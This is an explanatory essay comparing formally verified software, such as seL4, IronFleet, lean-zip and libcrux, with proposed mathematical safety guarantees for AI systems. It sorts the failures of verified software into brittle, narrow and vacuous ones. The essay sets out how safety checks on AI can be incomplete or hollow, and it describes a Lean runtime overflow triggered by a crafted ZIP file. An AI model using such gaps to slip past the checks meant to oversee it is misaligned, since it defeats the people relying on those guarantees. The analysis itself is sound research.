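# Where the comparison between verified software and guarantees for AI breaks down

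## What a verified kernel guarantees, and why it is compared with AI

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property in every case that a model of the system allows. A computer checks each step of the proof. The exact statement of the property is called the specification. Unlike testing, a proof covers even the cases nobody thought to try, provided they fall within the model. Engineers have verified chips, compilers, cryptographic libraries and a handful of operating systems this way, and some AI researchers now want something similar for AI.

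The usual reference point is seL4, an operating-system kernel that a team at the Australian research centre NICTA and the University of New South Wales verified in 2009. Some cite it as evidence that software can come with a mathematical guarantee, and argue that AI systems should have one too. Others reply that even seL4's guarantee holds only under assumptions, and that any proof about AI would need many more. Knowing exactly what the team proved and what it assumed helps in judging between these views.

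### The kernel and its proofs

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware, so a bug in it can undermine every program on the machine. To limit this risk, designers of microkernels keep the privileged code as small as they can and run the rest of the operating system, including device drivers, as ordinary programs. seL4 is a microkernel that manages memory, switches between running programs, carries messages between them and checks their permissions. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a version with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler, the processor-specific instructions for work that C cannot express.

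The proof connects three descriptions of this kernel. The abstract specification, at the top, sets out what each operation does but not how. For example, its rule for choosing the next program to run is to pick any that is ready, or idle. The executable specification, one level down, replaces this rule with a definite search through queues of different priority. The C code is the lowest level. All three are represented as mathematical objects in Isabelle/HOL, a program for building and checking proofs.

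A relation called refinement links each layer to the next. Let s be a state of the lower layer and σ a state of the upper one, and let R(s, σ) mean that the two correspond. The team had to show that whenever R(s, σ) holds and the lower layer can step from s to s′, the upper layer can step from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds. Refinement is transitive, so the C code refines the abstract specification, and everything the C code does has a counterpart there. If someone proves that a condition before an operation in the specification ensures another condition after it, the same is true of the C code.

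The proof establishes functional correctness, which means the code behaves only as specified. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop. The team also modelled user programs as able to make arbitrary changes to any memory they can access. The theorem therefore covers buggy and malicious programs as well as benign ones, and nobody had to predict what an attacker would try.

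Later proofs extended the result to the binary, the machine code that the processor runs, and to security properties. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports an automatic proof that the binary matches the C, so users of that version no longer have to trust the compiler. It also reports proofs that the specification has two security properties, integrity and confidentiality. As seL4's documentation defines them, integrity means that nobody can change data without permission, and confidentiality means that nobody can read it without permission. Both depend on how people set the system up. The proof doesn't guarantee integrity between two supposedly isolated programs if a developer gives them write access to each other.

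Verifying seL4 took far more work than writing it. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which nine went into general tools and libraries and eleven into seL4 itself, and it ran to 200,000 lines. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. Changing the kernel also takes a lot of work. When the team added a new kind of permission, it altered less than 5 percent of the code but needed about a person-year to repair the proof. Through verification, Klein and colleagues found 144 defects in the C code, after student projects and a port to another processor had found only 16. According to the seL4 project, no functional-correctness defect has appeared in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use, while its developers have found small defects in every class of unverified code. The project is reporting on its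 own work, though it has little to gain from admitting the defects in the unverified code.

### What the seL4 team takes for granted

Each of these theorems depends on conditions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. On ARM processors, about 340 lines of assembly code handle entry to and exit from the kernel and some direct work with the hardware. The team reviewed this code by hand but did not verify it. The same is true of roughly 1,200 lines of boot code, because the proofs begin with a kernel that has already loaded correctly and reached a consistent state. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts, so the theorems may not hold if, for example, someone tampers with the chip or runs it too hot. The assembly code must also manage the processor's caches (small, fast copies of parts of memory) so that they never change the kernel's behavior.

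The proofs also depend on two assumptions about memory. The kernel keeps programs apart using virtual memory, which can also affect how the kernel reads its own data. The team proved the conditions that it believes make this harmless, but Isabelle did not check that the set of conditions was complete, so the team could have missed one. The second assumption concerns devices such as network cards, which can write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty one could overwrite the kernel. The proofs hold only if such devices are absent or behave correctly, so in practice somebody has to verify their drivers as well.

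The last two assumptions are that higher-order logic, in which the team wrote the proofs, is consistent and that Isabelle checked this particular proof correctly. The team considers both very safe, partly because a small separate program can recheck the result, and advises concerned readers to focus on the hardware and the boot code instead.

Everything on the list belongs to the trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but has not been proved correct. Verifying the binary removed the compiler from this base, but moving code out of the kernel does not remove that code from it. For example, seL4 leaves decisions about memory allocation to programs outside the kernel, and Klein and colleagues concede that anyone who relies on the whole system must still trust the allocator.

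One assumption on the list is known to be false. For full confidentiality, the hardware model would have to include every channel through which information can travel, and the seL4 developers write, "We know this not to be the case." Their model includes the kernel's storage channels, which are places where one program could leave traces for another to find, but it leaves out timing. A program can sometimes learn a secret without reading it, for instance by measuring how long the machine takes over an operation whose duration depends on the secret. Such indirect routes are called side channels.

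The theorem is still valid. The team proved that no secret passes through any channel in the model, and a timing attack on the physical machine does not refute that. Concluding that the machine leaks no secrets requires the further premise that the model includes every channel in the machine, and that premise is false. The proof still supports a narrower conclusion, that no secret leaks through the kernel's storage channels. This is useful, but anyone worried about timing attacks has to address them by measurement and other means. When most of the other assumptions fail, not even a narrower guarantee remains. For example, if a cosmic ray flips a bit in the kernel's memory, the predictions no longer apply to that machine at all.

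Every seL4 result has the form "if assumptions A hold, then property P holds". No proof about a real system can guarantee more than that, because a proof doesn't establish whether A is true of a particular computer on a particular day. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, distinguish deductive claims about models from inductive claims about the world, which rest on observation. They also show how easily people overlook the assumptions. In February 2018 Google listed more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words like "unhackable" or "bug free". Even specialists find the theorem difficult. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, reported that he needed about a week's work to understand it well enough for two lectures. The proof's practical value to an evaluator is the labour it saves, since she can examine A instead of thousands of lines of C.

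### A proof about a model

The point that a proof concerns a model is much older than seL4. Brian Cantwell Smith introduced it in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) with a false alarm from 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The officers on duty decided that an attack was unlikely, in part because Khrushchev was in New York at the time. Smith argued that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the alarm, because the program had done what it should according to the designers' model, which did not include the moon.

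Smith pictured the computer, the model and the world as three boxes in a row. Logicians have a precise theory of how programs and descriptions relate to the model, he wrote, but no theory of how the model relates to the world. He therefore wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", since they show only that a program and a specification agree. The specification can also be wrong. Suppose it requires a program to take a number C and return A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, a program that returns 1 and 14 meets the specification but is useless for factoring. Nancy Leveson, in a column that egdaylight quotes, traces virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements.

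Klein and colleagues grant that a cynic might object that their proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification, and they agree with the cynic. They reply that the specification is a third of the length of the code and much easier to reason about. The later proofs of integrity and confidentiality strengthen that reply, because they check the specification against properties that users would recognise that they want.

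The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification* (1988) that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". He reasoned that we can prove things about algorithms because they are logical structures, but programs make physical machines do things, and our knowledge of physical machines comes from experience and is always uncertain. He was responding to C. A. R. Hoare, one of the founders of the field, who had written that every consequence of running a program can in principle be deduced from its text. Fetzer also rejected an earlier argument against verification. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, argues that mathematicians trust a theorem because their colleagues have scrutinized its proof, and that proofs about programs never get this scrutiny. Machine checking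 has since made that objection much weaker.

Fetzer's article caused an outcry, and the logician Jon Barwise reviewed the debate for mathematicians in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). Bevier, Young and a different Smith replied to Fetzer that a detailed enough model of the hardware makes the gap between model and machine negligible. They argued that a physical AND gate differs very little from the corresponding function in logic, and that dismissing all such models would mean dismissing physics. Dobson and Randell criticized both sides. They thought that the verifiers had oversold their work, and that Fetzer had treated proofs as explaining why a program runs correctly when they are only evidence that it will. Barwise thought the dispute was about applied mathematics in general. People commit what he called the Fallacy of Identification when they forget that a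 model is different from the thing it models. There is usually no way to prove that the model fits, but one can have good grounds for believing it does.

Fetzer was right about the logic, but his argument applies just as well to bridges, and nobody concludes that engineers should stop calculating. On its own, it gives no reason to trust a proof about an AI system less than a proof about a kernel, because both fall short of certainty for the same reason. Barwise's version is more useful because it makes the matter one of degree, depending on how good the evidence is that the mathematical model fits what it describes. He thought this evidence was unusually good for computers, because people build them and know how they work. It is far from obvious that the same is true of a trained neural network or the people who use it.

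### From kernels to AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a paper by seventeen researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes that powerful AI systems should come with guarantees of this general type. The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. One of the paper's examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen, and the world model has to relate molecular structure to disease. The AI can remain opaque, because a verifier can check its outputs instead of its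 internal workings.

The parallel with seL4 is close, except that the world model has to cover much more than the seL4 team's model of a processor. By the proposal's definition, it should include all future effects that bear on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues do not claim that this is achievable everywhere, and they grade each component by how much safety it would give. At level 0, the world model's assumptions are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a black-box simulator, and level 4 is a model formally verified against the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. Specifications go up to level 7, a complete encoding of everything humans might want. Verifiers go up to level 10, and a proof like seL4's counts as level 9. One system may mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of its interactions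 with people.

They expect the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. One reply is that the guarantee can include the uncertainty. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved the system safe within the model for n steps. Then one should believe the system will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps, this lower bound is 99.9 percent if ε is one in a million, and about 37 percent if ε is one in a thousand. The calculation is correct, but ε can't be derived from the proof, so someone has to supply it separately.

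Another reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate models are possible. That may be so, though a model buried in such a system is no use to a verifier until people can get it out and check it. Their most general reply is that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that a world model at least brings them into the open. This is a good answer to someone who would rather rely on testing. It does less against someone who puts an AI guarantee next to a kernel's and finds it wanting, which is what the argument by analogy does:

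1. The best-verified software still fails, and when it does, it fails through its assumptions.
2. A guarantee for an AI system would rest on more assumptions than a kernel's guarantee, with weaker evidence for them.
3. A conditional guarantee deserves no more trust than its assumptions do.
4. So a guarantee for an AI system deserves less trust than a kernel's.

The seL4 record supports the first premise, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the hardware. But failures are concentrated in the proof's assumptions partly because the proof has eliminated them from the code. This pattern reflects verification's success and shouldn't count against it.

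Whether the second premise holds depends on the property being guaranteed. Guaranteeing that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a model of much of human life, far more than is needed to guarantee that a DNA synthesiser never produces certain listed pathogens. The 2024 proposal recommends starting with tasks of the latter kind. The number of assumptions is also a poor guide to how reliable a guarantee is, because one shaky assumption can weaken it more than twenty solid ones.

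"Less trust" in the conclusion could mean several things. An AI guarantee might be more easily lost than a kernel's because one of its assumptions fails. It might hold for years but not cover most of what people fear, just as seL4's confidentiality theorem does not cover timing channels. Or nobody might manage to state or prove the guarantee at all. These problems call for different responses, and the analogy does not distinguish between them.

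Which of them applies depends on how AI systems differ from kernels. Dalrymple and colleagues refer to a list of challenges that Sanjit Seshia, one of their co-authors, had drawn up in 2022 with two colleagues. Its running example is a car that brakes automatically when a neural network spots an obstacle in the camera image. To verify anything one needs a property to prove, a model of the system and a model of its environment, and the car makes trouble on all three counts. (The list has two further items, faster tools for automated reasoning and methods for designing AI systems to be correct from the start, which bear more on how to get a proof than on what it would be worth.)

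The first difficulty is writing the property to be proved in mathematical terms. "Keep a safe distance from every object" is fairly easy to write this way, but "recognise every pedestrian" requires a formal definition of a pedestrian. Harm is even harder to define, because people disagree about whether a given person has suffered any. The seL4 team only had to relate permissions to data in memory.

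An AI system is also harder to analyze than a kernel. The seL4 team designed its kernel with the proof in mind and rewrote code that held up the proof. The networks in Seshia's example had up to 60 million numerical parameters, small by today's standards, and training, not a programmer, set their values. A single camera image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible values. Verifiers have handled huge input spaces before, for example in digital circuits, but circuits have a design that an engineer can explain.

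A guarantee also depends on what is assumed about the environment. The seL4 team could allow user programs to do anything, because those programs can reach the kernel only through a narrow interface that the kernel controls. If a proof about an autonomous car allowed other drivers to do anything, some collision would always be possible, so no car could be proved safe. The proof therefore needs an assumption about how people drive, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

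## Brittle guarantees and narrow guarantees, told apart on the failures of verified software

Someone who trusts a guarantee about an AI system less than one about a kernel may fear that the system will easily lose the proved property, or that the property leaves out much of the harm that matters. For example, suppose engineers have proved that a hospital pump's software never runs the motor faster than the rate a nurse has entered. If a memory chip fails, the pump may lose this property and run the motor too fast. If the nurse types 50 instead of 5, the pump keeps the property, but the patient still gets an overdose.

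Let H be the event that the system does harm during some period, and P the event that the proved property holds throughout that period. Harm can occur with the property or without it, so

Pr(H) = Pr(H and not-P) + Pr(H and P).

Suppose the engineers have proved that A implies P, where A stands for all their assumptions together. The first term measures how brittle the guarantee is, and it is at most Pr(not-A), because P can be false only if A is false. The second term measures how narrow the guarantee is. It consists of harm that the proof doesn't cover, so the proof puts no limit on it.

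If 100,000 pumps run for a year and 30 of them give an overdose, two after memory faults and 28 after typing errors, the brittleness is 2 in 100,000 and the narrowness is 28 in 100,000. Memory chips that never failed would prevent two overdoses. A better keypad, or a second nurse to check the number, might prevent most of the others.

The first term is itself a product:

Pr(H and not-P) = Pr(not-A) × Pr(H and not-P, given not-A).

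Brittleness therefore depends both on how likely an assumption is to fail and on how much is lost when it does. A pump whose clock runs one percent fast gives a slightly wrong dose, while a pump with corrupted memory might do anything. It also matters whether anyone notices the failure. A pump that stops and sounds an alarm endangers a patient for a minute, but one that runs too fast without an alarm may do so for months. Every extra month adds to the first term.

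We have to fix P before we can sort failures this way. seL4's timing channels are an example of narrowness if P is that no secret leaks through the kernel's storage channels, but of brittleness if P is that the machine leaks no secrets at all. P should be the property stated in the theorem, even when the system is advertised as guaranteeing more.

A vacuous guarantee is formally true but rules out almost nothing. Its property may be trivial (the motor always runs at some speed), its bound may be too loose (an overdose has a probability of at most 1), or its assumptions may never be met (the pump is safe if it is never connected to a patient). A narrow guarantee removes some danger. The pump's proof excludes every overdose that a programming mistake would have caused, even if typing errors still cause others. To tell the two apart, an evaluator can look for a faulty system that the proof would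 have rejected, and judge the guarantee vacuous if there is none.

### Mars landers and perfect software

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the 2024 proposal for guaranteed safe AI, uses Mars landers to argue that formal proofs have never guaranteed an outcome in the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the verification tool PropCheck to show that the onboard software would not fail because of bugs. Their proof did not cover the landing as a whole, or even the transistors in the lander's computer. Dickson notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the failures. Perfect software would therefore have lowered the failure rate only from about 50 percent to 40 percent.

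In the formula, H is the loss of the mission and P is the software working as it should. If the software is perfect, the first term is zero, and the remaining 40 percent is all Pr(H and P). None of those losses would reveal a flaw in the proof. For example, a rocket exploding shortly after launch would not refute a theorem about the lander's software.

Dickson's figure for software comes from *A Study on Mars Probe Failures* (Biswal and Annavarapu, 2021), which counts probes instead of missions. One launch can carry several probes, so an orbiter that fails with a lander still attached counts as two failures. The paper's tables list 35 failed probes and 31 successful ones, although its text gives 33 of each. Biswal and Annavarapu attribute six of the 35 failures, or 17 percent, to software or programming. Without the nine probes that were lost before their own missions could begin, the share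 is six out of 26, or 23 percent. A fifth is therefore a fair round figure for software's share of the failures, and a half is fair for the share of probes that failed. By the tables' numbers, perfect software would have reduced the losses from 35 of the 66 probes to 29, or from 53 percent to 44 percent.

The calculation assumes that a mission saved from a software fault goes on to succeed, but it would still face everything else that destroys spacecraft. In Dickson's example, 90 out of 100 missions escape software faults, and 40 of those 90 fail anyway. If the ten rescued missions failed at the same rate, four or five of them would fail too, and the overall failure rate would drop only to about 44 percent.

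Dickson's average also combines sixty years of spaceflight. Twenty-five of the 35 failed probes were Soviet, and several never got beyond Earth orbit. In Biswal and Annavarapu's list, software accounts for four of the 13 failures since 1990, or four of the eight that remain when probes that never started work are excluded. These numbers are small, but they suggest that software accounts for well over a fifth of the danger to a modern lander. A proof about its software would therefore be less narrow than Dickson's average implies.

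The most doubtful presupposition is that verification could make software perfect. Biswal and Annavarapu's programming category includes wrong commands that people sent from Earth, and one such command ended the Soviet Phobos 1 mission in 1988. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because a ground software file gave thruster data in English instead of metric units. A proof that the onboard code met its specification would not necessarily have prevented either loss.

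*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* (Prokop, 2024) found the same pattern in a larger set, 55 serious incidents between 1962 and 2023, most of them in aerospace. Errors in code or logic were the largest group, but Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, regards very few of them as programmer mistakes. More often a requirement was missing, or nobody had foreseen the situation. In 40 percent of the incidents, code that nobody had thought to write would have averted the problem. In one of these, the Mars Polar Lander's software misread a signal as touchdown and shut off the engine too early. None of the 55 incidents came from an operating system, a programming language or a development tool, so verifying those components would have prevented none of them.

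Dickson's "perfect" software does the right thing in every situation, whereas verified software does what its specification requires. His 40 percent is therefore a lower limit on the failures that would remain after a proof about the code, unless the specification is as good as the code. This strengthens his point about narrowness, but the proof would still be worthwhile, because saving even five missions in 100 would be very valuable. Engineers can also see this kind of gap before launch. They know that a proof about the software doesn't cover the parachute, which they can test.

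### Assumptions that turned out to be false

Brittleness is harder to see in advance, and the best evidence about it comes from software that failed despite having a machine-checked proof. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines three systems that keep copies of the same data on several machines. The copies have to stay consistent even when machines crash or messages get lost. Two of the systems, IronFleet and Verdi, implement established protocols for getting machines to agree on the order of requests. The third, Chapar, is a data store that should never show anyone an effect without its cause.

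The team read the code and documentation to identify the developers' assumptions, and turned each one into a hypothesis about what might break. They tested the systems with a tool that duplicates network packets, cuts disk writes short and returns spurious errors. When they found a fault in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they also tested for faults known from unverified software.

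They found 16 faults but none in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to program, even after looking there for more than eight months. For comparison, they sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555, with at least one in each system. They decline to compare the totals, because the unverified systems are far larger and have many more users. Their explanation for finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems is plausible. A verified component can violate its property only if a programmer makes a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, happens to hide it.

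Eleven of the 16 faults were in the shim layer, the unverified code that joins the verified code to the operating system. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications. We can't tell from a fault's location alone whether it shows brittleness. Verdi's and Chapar's developers had proved that their servers never give certain wrong answers, but they had not tried to prove that the servers always answer. A server that only crashes therefore still has the proved property.

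| Where the fault lay | Faults | Effect | Shortcoming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 5 | Wrong results or lost data | Brittle |
| Shim layer | 6 | Servers crash, hang or miss updates | Narrow |
| Verification tools | 3 | Faulty programs can pass, or the prover cannot run | Brittle |
| IronFleet's specification | 1 | A behaviour that users expect goes unchecked | Narrow |
| A check in a Chapar client | 1 | The check can never fail | Vacuous |

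All five brittle cases in the shim layer began with a false assumption about the network, the disk, a library or the contents of clients' requests. Chapar used an algorithm that presupposes a reliable network, but sent its messages by UDP, which can lose packets or deliver them twice. When an old update arrived a second time, it could overwrite a newer one, so a client could see the reply to a request without the request. Verdi's shim layer deleted the old copy of the data on disk before it had safely written the new one, and a crash at that moment destroyed both. In another case, a Verdi server restarted while the operating system had too many files open, failed to open its saved data, and answered clients as though nobody had ever stored anything.

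The verification tools could fail more completely. IronFleet's build tool looked for the verifier's message that it had finished, and stopped reading before the next message, which reported that the prover had crashed. When the prover crashed, the build tool would accept any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. The prover did crash in the version people downloaded, because the package included the wrong libraries. So the assumption that the tools worked was false in that version, and passing the check was no evidence that a program was correct, but no warning appeared. Fonseca and colleagues found no bug in IronFleet's running code that had got through this way.

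A case from April 2026 shows that many programs can depend on one assumption. Ten AI agents had written and verified lean-zip, a file compression library, in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. One of the library's main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to Claude, an AI agent, in case it gave up on code it knew was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software large amounts of malformed input, for about 19 hours.

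In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers exposed no memory fault in the verified code, but they did expose one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. The runtime is separate from Lean's proof checker, which had a fault of its own in 2026. When a program asks for space for n bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for a header. If n is close to the largest number the machine can represent, the sum wraps round to about 23. The runtime then reserves only that many bytes, and the program copies a whole file into them. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file could cause this. The fault was in every version of Lean 4 up to that date, and a fix was awaiting approval.

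This failure shows brittleness, because an attacker who can overwrite memory may be able to change anything the program does, including whatever its developers proved about it. The clean result for the verified code is weaker evidence than 105 million runs might suggest. Fuzzers of this kind find crashes and memory faults, and Lean prevents most memory faults in any program, even one with no theorem proved about it. The agent itself credited Lean's type system. The fuzzers hardly tested the theorem's claim that decompression returns the original data.

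### Harm that leaves the property intact

The fuzzers also crashed lean-zip through its archive reader. A ZIP archive records the size of each compressed file inside it, and the reader requested that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the archive. A 156-byte archive that listed several exabytes of contents made the program run out of memory. Nobody had proved any theorem about the archive reader, and the theorems about compression remained true, so the guarantee was narrow. Checking the recorded size would have stopped both attacks on lean-zip, although other Lean programs would still have needed the repair to the runtime.

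Even the theorem about compression is narrower than it looks. It would hold if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged, so it does not by itself show that the library makes files smaller. lean-zip's developers also proved other things about the compression format.

The six shim-layer faults that only stopped servers belong here too. Some came from false assumptions. For example, Verdi's developers had assumed that a client's request always arrives in one piece, and half a request could crash the server. The proved property still held despite the false assumption, because a crashed server gives no wrong answers. In one case the verified code itself brought the server down. If one machine fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the code that listed what it had missed ran out of stack memory, which the proof did not cover. The list would have been correct if the server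 had been able to finish it. Leaving crashes out of the guarantee is a serious omission for systems meant to keep a service running when machines fail.

IronFleet's specification had a subtler gap. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, and the server must avoid carrying out the same request twice, or one payment could become two. IronFleet's code did avoid this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the code so that it no longer recognised repeated requests, and the program still passed verification. They also used IronFleet's own tools to prove that its specification allowed a single request to move a counter to any value.

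The developers confirmed that the specification did not require each request to be carried out exactly once, but they did not accept that this was a bug. They had set out to prove linearizability, a standard property that, as they understood it, does not include this requirement. They said an application could filter out repeated requests itself. Fonseca and colleagues replied that most applications expect the library to do it. Both sides agreed about what the proof covered, so the dispute was about how narrow a guarantee can be before its name misleads people. The gap had not harmed any users, because the code handled repeated requests correctly even though the specification did not require it to. But a programmer could later have broken that behavior without invalidating the proof.

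### The dispute over libcrux

A dispute over two cryptographic libraries was about what developers mean when they call code verified. Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified software, publishes the libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs, and the messaging service Signal relies on both. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) quotes Cryspen's claim that libcrux offers "the highest level of assurance" and lists faults that users would not expect after reading that claim. Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software extended the list to thirteen vulnerabilities, and his *Verification Theatre* (2026) places nine of them in unverified code. One of the nine made Signal's quantum-resistant encryption fail to decrypt real messages.

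Several of the nine are clear cases of narrowness. hpke-rs gives each message a number that must never repeat under the same key. According to RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026), an advisory in a public database of flaws in Rust software, the library stored its counter in 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion messages the counter silently returned to zero and the numbers repeated. A second advisory, RustSec's *Missing Check for All-Zero X25519 Shared Secret* (2026), reports that one configuration of hpke-rs omitted a check that the relevant standard requires. A proof that a cipher computes exactly the right function would still hold while other code used the cipher in these unsafe ways.

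Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, answered the first disclosures on 12 February 2026 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He acknowledged two faults in libcrux. He had introduced one himself, in a substitute routine that never ran on his test machines, and the other was in an unverified wrapper. He pointed out that not all of libcrux was verified yet, that its repository documented which parts were, and that users had to trust the compiler and the proof tools in any case. "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code," he wrote, and he invited people to look for some.

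Kobeissi's other four vulnerabilities, which came out after this reply, all lie in the specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", describes three of them. These concern ML-KEM, a standard method for two parties to agree on a secret key, meant to withstand quantum computers. The specification of the step that expands a compressed number contains the wrong rounding constant. The specification of another step leaves out a conversion and so adds numbers written in two incompatible forms. The third error is a lemma, an intermediate result in the proof, that certain twelve-bit numbers always fit into a single bit. Symbolic Software (2026) reports the fourth vulnerability, a wrong specification of multiplication in the standard signature method ML-DSA. It makes some axioms false, and the proofs for one version of the code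 depend on those axioms.

The rounding error is easy to confirm. Zero should expand to zero, but for numbers compressed to a single bit the specification gives 832. Symbolic Software overstates the error when it writes that the specification is wrong for every input at every level of compression. At the mildest level, the specification uses a constant that is 640 too large and divides by 2,048, so just over two thirds of inputs still come out right.

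Symbolic Software itself reports that in all three ML-KEM cases the program was correct and the error was in the mathematics written about it. Attempting a proof should have exposed these errors, because nobody can prove that code computing the right function matches a specification that describes a different one. The two wrong ML-KEM specifications dated from August 2024 and survived because the build system was set to "admit" their modules, which means accepting what they state without checking a proof. It also admitted a group of slow modules, including the one with the false lemma, unless someone switched on the full check. Symbolic Software found no automated run that switched it on. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the module with the false lemma as verified for correctness.

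Bhargavan had written that Cryspen re-verifies all the code before accepting any change. The build settings that Symbolic Software quotes contradict this for these modules. His statement about bugs is easier to defend, because none of the four errors made the running program compute a wrong result. But it is little reassurance if nobody had checked the proofs of the modules without known bugs.

The guarantee for those modules was vacuous by the test given above, because the build would have accepted faulty code just as readily. The false axioms in ML-DSA have a similar effect for a different reason. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a successful proof from false axioms can't be relied on. Chapar's client had a small version of the same problem. Its developers meant to check that anyone who could see a post could also see its photo. By mistake, the program checked again that the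 post was there, inside a branch that ran only if it was. The check always succeeded, so the client passed verification without being tested for a missing photo.

Kobeissi isn't neutral. His firm says Cryspen blocked its account and closed the corrections it had submitted. His paper is also a preprint. But others can check most of what he reports against the public code, and Cryspen fixed two further ML-DSA faults in March 2026 and credited him with finding them. He also compared libcrux with a verified library from Amazon, which had the same types of failure but clearer documentation and proofs that run automatically. This suggests the vacuous proofs resulted more from how Cryspen ran its project than from formal verification itself. Cryspen's *Security Policy* now promises an advisory for every bug-fix release from February 2026 on, so users can at least find out when something has failed.

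### Finding and repairing the faults

Most of these faults were small and needed only small repairs. IronFleet's developers fixed their build tool by changing the order in which it looked for two messages. Changing one constant corrects the ML-KEM rounding error, and replacing a 1 with a 12 corrects the false lemma. In the three distributed systems, the specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools that contained the faults typically came to a few hundred lines, a tiny part of everything the proofs assumed. The mistake in the Lean runtime is also in a single function, but thousands of otherwise unrelated programs may call it.

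Testing the boundary between verified and unverified code would have caught most of them. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that detects 13 of their 16 faults. They built it after finding the faults, so it may not do as well on new ones, but it shows that such tests are possible to write. This is partly because a proof requires developers to state what the verified code assumes about everything around it. People can test specifications too. One of the team's tools damages a program at random and looks for damaged versions that still pass verification. It rediscovered the gap in IronFleet's specification after an average of 18 to about 8,000 attempts, depending on the function. Expanding a zero would have been enough to expose the error in the ML-KEM specification.

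The tests missed three faults: the check that could never fail, a verifier that reported success when a user interrupted it, and the verified code that ran out of stack memory. The last is also hard to fix, because Verdi's developers would have to prove how much memory their program uses, and Fonseca and colleagues did not see how to do that for a distributed system.

Elsewhere the developers could usually keep their proofs. Because the theorems are conditional, making a failed assumption true again restores the guarantee. Once someone repairs the Lean runtime, for example, every theorem about lean-zip can stay unchanged. Errors in a specification take more work to fix. Bhargavan reports that in nine years of HACL*, an older verified library that he helped to build, the developers twice found such errors and had to change both code and proofs, but they could still keep the great majority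 of 245,000 lines of verified source.

This record is weaker evidence than it appears. Fonseca and colleagues warn against generalising from 16 faults in three systems, which were research prototypes. They also left the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier out of their search, so the concentration of faults at the boundary partly reflects where they looked. More generally, we know only about the faults that someone found, and those were probably the easiest to find and repair.

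The repairs also depended on knowing what the correct behaviour was. The ML-KEM standard defines how a compressed number expands, and the rules for UDP allow a packet to arrive twice. Even the disagreement about IronFleet ended when the developers added a comment to the source code saying that the specification does not require each request to be carried out exactly once.

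## Exact software properties and inexact harms

A cryptographic standard can define exactly what a program should compute, but no standard defines manipulation with anything like the same precision. This difference is the basis of an argument against guarantees for open-ended AI systems, which are systems that accept tasks and situations nobody listed in advance:

1. A proof covers only what its specification states.
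2. The harms people fear most from open-ended AI systems, such as deception, manipulation and help with dangerous projects, have no agreed exact statement.
3. So no proof can cover those harms.

A proof covers only what its specification states, for kernels as much as for chatbots. Whether the harms lack an agreed exact definition is a factual question, and there is some evidence about it. Even if they do, a specification can rule out a harm without mentioning it. Suppose a clinic's chatbot can only give one of ten answers that the staff wrote. If the ten answers are decent, the chatbot can't manipulate patients, and nobody has to define manipulation to see this. To conclude that proof can't rule out a harm, we would also have to show that no exact property both rules it out and leaves the system useful. That may be true of some harms and false of others.

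### Specifications that miss what people meant

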